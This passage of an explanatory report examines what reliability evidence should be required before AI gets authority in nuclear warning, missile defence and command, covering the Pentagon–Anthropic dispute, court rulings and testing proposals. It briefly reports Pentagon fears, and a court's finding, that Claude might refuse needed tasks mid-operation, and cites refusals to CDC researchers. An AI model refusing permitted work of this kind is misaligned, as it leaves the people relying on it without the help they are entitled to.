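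An automatic system reduces the risk of war only if it deters more wars than it starts. Let D be the yearly chance of a deliberate attack without the system, s the share of attacks that the system would deter, and F the yearly chance that it launches by mistake. Treating the two kinds of war as equally bad, it helps only if

s × D > F.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 a year and the system would deter a tenth of attacks. To do more good than harm, it would have to launch by mistake less than once in 10,000 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating this from its record alone would take 30,000 years without a mistaken launch. If a country's submarines already make retaliation very likely, the system would probably deter much less than a tenth of attacks, so the limit on mistaken launches would be even stricter. Surveys suggesting that automated launch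 makes threats more credible are evidence about how many attacks the system would deter, but not about how often it would launch by mistake.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Speed and human limits became an issue in a contract negotiation between the Pentagon and Anthropic in autumn 2025. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's language model Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon now wanted permission for "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

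Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, tested these limits by asking Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would let the military use Claude to stop a hypothetical missile attack on the United States. Albergotti (2026) first reported the conversation in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. The Philadelphia Inquirer then carried a Washington Post version, *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*. Michael gave his own account on a podcast, which SecurityWeek summarised in *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. The accounts disagree about the missile, the date and Amodei's answer.

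| Whose account | The attack and the date | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| People familiar with the administration, in Albergotti | Hypersonic missiles, early December 2025 | The Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack |
| People familiar with Anthropic's view, in Albergotti | The same | It offered an exception for missile defence |
| A defence official, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | One intercontinental missile, January 2026 | The Pentagon could call and they would work it out |
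| Michael, in SecurityWeek | One Chinese hypersonic missile with 90 seconds to respond, no date given | It offered an exception |

An Anthropic spokesman called the story that Amodei wanted a phone call "patently false". He told Albergotti that every version of the contract the company had proposed "would enable our models to support missile defense and similar uses". Amodei may have given a clumsy answer at first. But Michael's own account supports Anthropic's claim that it was willing to allow missile defence, which is the more important point.

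Michael objected to having to ask Anthropic for exceptions. He recalled that the company offered one for the missile and then another for a swarm of drones, and he told the podcast's hosts that he could not predict every use the military would have for AI over the next 20 years. This is a reasonable objection to a supplier's contract, since a commander needs to know beforehand what a tool will do, but it is not evidence that one permission should cover every use. Michael said the Pentagon was itself developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to risk, so he and Anthropic disagreed largely about who should make those distinctions.

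He also argued that automatic interception carries little risk, because it happens in space and the target is something aimed at the United States. That is fair for a warhead in space, where there are no airliners, but a hypersonic glider spends most of its flight in the atmosphere. He added that a human operator might be unable to pick out the target by eye, but this supports using AI only if the AI can pick it out. In their accounts, neither side explains what a language model would have contributed in those 90 seconds.

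Anthropic's claim about reliability was narrower than the dispute sometimes suggested. In February 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. He supported partly autonomous weapons, thought fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical, and offered to help make AI reliable enough for them. The statement is useful testimony from a developer with a commercial reason to say the opposite, but it does not mention nuclear command or give a failure rate.

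The Pentagon also worried about reliability, but it feared that the system would fail to act. After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Anthropic asked its partner Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the inquiry routine. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael began to fear a guardrail might make Claude refuse a request in the middle of the next operation and put soldiers at risk. A missile-defence system has to avoid both this failure and the one Anthropic feared, in which weapons fire when they should not.

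### The outcome so far

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The court noted that Anthropic could not access Claude once the military was running it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

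A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that this law did not require proof of malice. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. That agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, so the refusals are weak evidence about the version built for national security work.

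Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request in a brief, warning that the ruling could discourage AI companies from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

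The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. Vincent reported the plan in September in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" and that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk.

Neither court had to decide whether AI is reliable enough to run a weapon by itself, and changing suppliers has not settled that question. Michael said in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had accepted "all lawful use". Yet OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Read literally, those limits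 could be stricter on missile defence than the terms Anthropic says it offered.

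## What would have to be shown before AI is given more authority

The Pentagon wanted one permission for "all lawful uses" of Claude, while Anthropic offered exceptions for particular tasks. Regardless of who should write the rules, reliability has to be judged task by task, because software that is good enough to schedule repairs may be far from good enough to sort missile warnings. More than 60 specialists discussed this at a February 2026 meeting, which the Federation of American Scientists summarised in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). They listed eight uses of AI in nuclear forces, from weapons research to directing the forces themselves, and found that debate became unproductive when people treated "AI" as a single thing.

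### How the task sets the threshold

A readiness threshold is the evidence a system must produce before it is given a stated task and level of authority. The earlier limit of L/C can be extended to show why this threshold varies so much. Suppose a system makes N decisions a year and gets a share e of them wrong. If people fail to stop a share a of those errors, and each one that gets through costs C, the expected yearly loss is N × e × a × C. To keep this below an acceptable loss L,

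e ≤ L / (N × a × C).

Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions a year about when to service equipment. Inspectors catch 99% of its mistakes, each mistake they miss costs $100,000, and the military will accept a loss of $1 million a year. The software can therefore be wrong up to 10% of the time, and checking a few hundred ordinary decisions would show whether it meets that limit.

Now suppose a system gives one recommendation a year on nuclear use. People accept a tenth of its wrong recommendations, and each one they accept kills 100 million people. If the government will accept an expected loss of one life every ten years, the system may be wrong only once in 100 million recommendations. By the rule of three, showing this would take 300 million tests without an error. These figures are invented, but no plausible change to them would bring the two limits close together.

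*C* is lower when people can reverse an error, and *a* is lower when they have more time to catch one. Realistic tests are not in the formula because they affect whether anyone can show that a system is reliable enough, not how reliable it must be. A system could therefore fail to qualify even for a task with a fairly lenient limit because nobody can test it realistically. False alarms and missed attacks also need separate limits because their consequences differ.

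Waiting for evidence also carries risks. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order to speed up the approval of anti-drone systems. The order requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and allows interim approvals where tests indicate a low or manageable risk. This is reasonable for anti-drone systems, because testers can fly drones at them as often as they like. The order also bars repeated safety reviews of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates new risk. For machine-learning software, retraining should count as such a change.

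### Four tasks compared

The table applies this reasoning to four tasks. It is the author's own synthesis, and no government has adopted these thresholds.

| Task | Harm from an error, and time to catch it | Evidence needed | Can anyone obtain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance scheduling | A late or needless repair, usually reversible; days or weeks | A year's trial alongside the existing schedule with no increase in breakdowns; fixed inspection dates that the software cannot postpone | Yes |
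| Sorting early-warning data | A false alarm or a hidden launch; minutes | No misses in about 3,000 real launches; no more false alarms than the present system; tests with jammed and missing data; crews that catch planted errors | Yes for single launches in peacetime, no for a large attack |
| Assigning interceptors | A wasted interceptor, a missed warhead or the loss of a friendly aircraft, irreversible once the interceptor hits; seconds | Proof that the software obeys fixed limits; near-best assignments in many thousands of simulated raids; live tests with varied decoys and friendly aircraft | Mostly for small raids, no for a large nuclear attack |
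| Advising on nuclear use | A mistaken launch or a failure to respond, irreversible; minutes | Agreed right answers; an extremely low rate of wrong advice; the same advice however staff word the question | No |

Even using AI to schedule maintenance needs some care. If a part is replaced early on the software's recommendation, engineers can't see whether it would have failed in service, so they have to test the removed part to find out whether the advice was right. The software could also make the same mistake about a part in every missile silo. Introducing the software at a few sites first would limit the damage.

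Software that assigns interceptors is easier to test when testers can calculate the best answer, as they often can. Suppose a defender has 12 interceptors for four warheads, and each interceptor has an independent 65% chance of a hit. Firing three at each warhead gives an 84% chance of stopping all four. Firing six at one warhead and two at each of the others gives a 67% chance. Testers can compare the software's choices with the best ones in many simulated raids.

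This would show that the software assigns interceptors well when it has identified the targets correctly. Engineers might prove that it never fires at a track marked as friendly, but in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a friendly Tornado and a friendly F/A-18 that had been marked as missiles. Identification therefore needs its own threshold, and so does permission to fire without a person's approval.

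Advice on nuclear use fails for a different reason. An error rate requires agreed right answers, which more computing power or better simulations would not supply. A government could still test parts of the job that have factual answers, such as whether a summary correctly reports which sensors detected a launch. Passing those tests would justify using the software to check summaries, but not to recommend a response.

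### What the existing proposals would measure

Several organisations have proposed ways to gather such evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends that the Pentagon, Strategic Command and the agency that maintains the warheads write a common framework for assessing the risks of AI. Evaluators would measure confabulation and operators' reliance on AI. They would also attack the system in known ways and observe how the software and its operators responded. The memo also suggests adding the Pentagon's AI office and DARPA to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees decisions about the arsenal, because the council lacks AI specialists.

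These measures suit a language model better than an infrared classifier. The broader list in the federation's 2026 report includes false alarms and model drift (the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change). The federation expects nuclear uses to need a much higher threshold than ordinary AI tools, but its report does not specify how high.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) proposes fail-safe reviews, which are periodic, independent examinations of how well a country's nuclear systems are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s. The initiative argues that AI may undermine three assumptions behind past reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that people can adequately test the technology.

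Such a review could reveal problems that a test of one program would miss. For example, it might show that an intelligence tool nobody regards as a nuclear system supplies part of the assessment used in a warning conference. But as an audit, it would only identify where evidence of reliability is missing, not produce that evidence.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, by Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), examines whether current test methods could produce the evidence needed to give AI more authority. It concerns AI agents that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools and sources. The researchers extracted 240 ways of testing military AI from 26 documents, mainly on American, British and NATO practice, and identified eight assumptions behind these methods. They argue that such agents weaken all eight assumptions.

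One example is an agent that tracks the ships and aircraft around a naval force. It passes both its observations and its own inferences to the next watch, and the relieving officer cannot tell which is which. The agent's memory has also changed since it was tested. Because nobody has altered the software, nothing triggers a new test, and the old results gradually become less relevant.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods cannot support a broad claim that such a system is reliable. More mature methods could support narrower claims, such as that an agent stays within a defined mission, obeys certain rules while running, or behaves differently between runs by a measured amount. The researchers want test results to come with conditions under which they stop being valid, and with named people responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

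This is the most detailed of the proposals, but the researchers inferred most of the problems from how agents work and did no experiments. They leave out conventional classifiers, the AI most likely to be used in early warning, and do not assess how well people can supervise an agent. They also find that some evidence can come only from use in service. That is a reason to introduce a planning tool gradually, since staff use it every day, but software that judges whether a nuclear attack is under way might not provide the missing evidence until the first attack.

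### Stopping a tool from taking on riskier work

Staff may also start using a tool for tasks it was not tested for. They might begin by using a language model to format reports, then to summarise them, and later to judge which threats matter most. The Federation of American Scientists report recommends "firebreaks", under which a support tool could not be given a more sensitive function without new tests, review and authorisation. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a project to design specific safeguards of this kind and test them in tabletop exercises.

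Conventional warfare shows how expectations of AI can change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026) reports that American targeting doctrine revised in April envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People initiate actions at present, and a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine describes a possible future and does not authorise any particular system, but a tool approved under present practice would need quite different evidence to be approved for initiating actions itself.

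### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The closest American rule to a binding threshold is the Department of Defense's directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. Before the second approval, testers must assess the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures requires new approval. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the approvals in cases of urgent military need.

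The directive requires the Pentagon's research chief to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but sets none itself. It calls for the risk of unintended attacks to be reduced to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and specifies that this does not mean avoiding risk by never firing. That is sensible for a defensive weapon, which can also do harm by failing to fire, but officials must still decide how much risk is acceptable. Human Rights Watch (2023) made a similar complaint about the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive does not define.

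The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, applies only to weapon systems. This is a problem for nuclear command, because the directive does not cover software that classifies infrared flashes or advises a president. It does cover missile interceptors, but supervised weapons for local defence do not need senior approval. A fully automatic shield over a whole country does not obviously fit that exemption, so Golden Dome might need approval, though the Pentagon could interpret the wording differently.

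CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. This change could bring Golden Dome's command network under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but would still leave out a warning system that only informs people. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also argues for updating the definitions.

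In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It also ordered officials to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days. The deadline for updating the directive passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

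Michael Horowitz, who had the job of updating the directive in 2022, is not very worried about the changes. He told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in its weapons. Commanders have a strong reason to reject a weapon that often fails, but this gives less protection against failures too rare to show up in tests or routine use. The Senate's draft defence bill would help a little by requiring the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress.

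### How civil nuclear regulators treat AI

Regulators of nuclear power stations have also begun to match their demands to the task. In a 2023 strategic plan, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission described four levels of AI use, ranging from software that gives a person information to software that makes decisions without human intervention. The commission expects higher levels to require closer scrutiny. In joint principles published in 2024, the American, British and Canadian regulators told developers to consider both the consequences of an AI failure and how much autonomy the system has, but set no numerical limits.

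The operator of a nuclear power station must convince an independent regulator that the station is safe, and the regulator can refuse a licence. *Fission for Algorithms*, by Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), argues that this process is valuable because engineers have to understand and explain why the design is safe. Guerra and Khlaaf therefore oppose using language models to write licensing documents, because engineers could submit plausible text without that understanding. Similarly, a contractor could submit a long list of passed tests for AI in a warning system without explaining why the tests resembled a real attack.

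Nuclear power also shows the limits of calculated risk. In 1975 an American study called WASH-1400 estimated the chances of a damaged reactor core, a release of radiation, and deaths among the public. It made safety analysis much more systematic, but it left out some causes of accidents, such as earthquakes and ageing equipment. A calculated failure rate for warning software would have the same weakness if it left out a kind of attack.

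Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, and Sarah Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones of their own, and have used talk of an arms race to justify accepting more risk. They want large AI models in military systems to meet the same risk thresholds as other safety-critical and defence technology.

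Guerra and Khlaaf see similar pressure on nuclear power's safety rules, this time to supply AI data centres with electricity quickly. One rule assumes that any dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk. Another requires operators to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable. Revising an old threshold is not necessarily wrong, but demand for electricity is not evidence that radiation is less dangerous than regulators thought.

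Khlaaf's criticism applies less to software that can help launch a nuclear weapon, because the US Air Force's rules for that software do not set a lower standard for AI, and a large neural network would probably fail them. Her criticism is persuasive for software that influences the decision to launch, which has no comparable public threshold. Holding a maintenance scheduler to the same standard would be excessive, but her argument does not require it, since safety engineers already adjust their requirements to the consequences of failure.

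### Hurricanes and nuclear attacks

The US National Hurricane Center, which began using AI models in June 2025, has had much better evidence for adopting AI than is available for nuclear command or missile defence. During a storm it issues a new forecast every six hours, and afterwards its staff reconstruct the storm's path and measure how far each forecast was from it. A busy season produces hundreds of forecasts checked this way.

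Google DeepMind's model has done well on this test. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and that the center ranks it among its best tools. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry found that, that season up to 6 September, it had predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. People still issue the official forecast, but they now know from experience how much weight to give the model.

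Good average scores over a long record can hide rare failures. In October 2023, before the US National Hurricane Center adopted AI, Hurricane Otis hit Acapulco as a Category 5 storm, although forecasters had expected a much weaker one only a day earlier. Forecasters can study Otis to prepare for similar storms. Officers preparing for a nuclear attack have no comparable attack to study and, unlike forecasters, face an opponent who will try to deceive them.

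### What missile warning could learn by running AI in parallel

Some parts of missile warning could still build a record like the hurricane center's. The AI would receive the same live data as the existing system, but nobody on duty would see its output. Engineers would later compare its answers with what had happened, not just with the existing system's answers, because if that system missed a launch that the AI detected, the AI's correct answer would count as a mistake.

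Detecting single launches is the best candidate for more authority. If satellites observed 1,000 launches a year, including space launches, missile tests and wartime launches, three years without a miss would show that the software missed fewer than one in 1,000 similar launches. Engineers could also compare its predicted landing points with where test missiles came down. The result would be less convincing if most of the launches used the same few kinds of rocket, so they would have to report results for each kind.

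Software could build a track record even faster by sorting harmless detections. There were about seven routine conferences a day in 1979 and early 1980, and at that rate the software would sort 3,000 real cases in about 14 months. It could also build a record of diagnosing faulty sensors, because technicians usually find out later what was wrong.

Establishing how often the software raises serious false alarms would take many years. Ten years without one would show only that they happen less than about once every three years. That would help compare the software with the present system, but would not show that the software was safe enough to trigger a launch. The record would also come almost entirely from peacetime and might not apply in a crisis.

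Running the software in parallel would not provide the missing evidence about large nuclear attacks. Iran's raids on Israel gave engineers data on more than 200 missiles in one attack, but those missiles were conventional and the American warning network was not under attack.

It also could not measure automation bias, because nobody would be relying on the output. Measuring that bias would require separate exercises with planted errors, on equipment with no connection to the live warning displays, to avoid a repeat of the November 1979 false alarm.

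Each new version of the software would need its own track record, which engineers could build faster by testing that version on old recordings its developers had not seen.

A good record on real launches could justify letting the software add possible launches to those an officer already examines. The officer would still see everything the existing system detected, so the software's mistakes would mostly waste the officer's time, as long as there were not too many. Letting it remove detections from the officer's screen would require much stronger evidence, because one wrongly removed detection could be the first sign of an attack, and the officer would not know there was anything to check.
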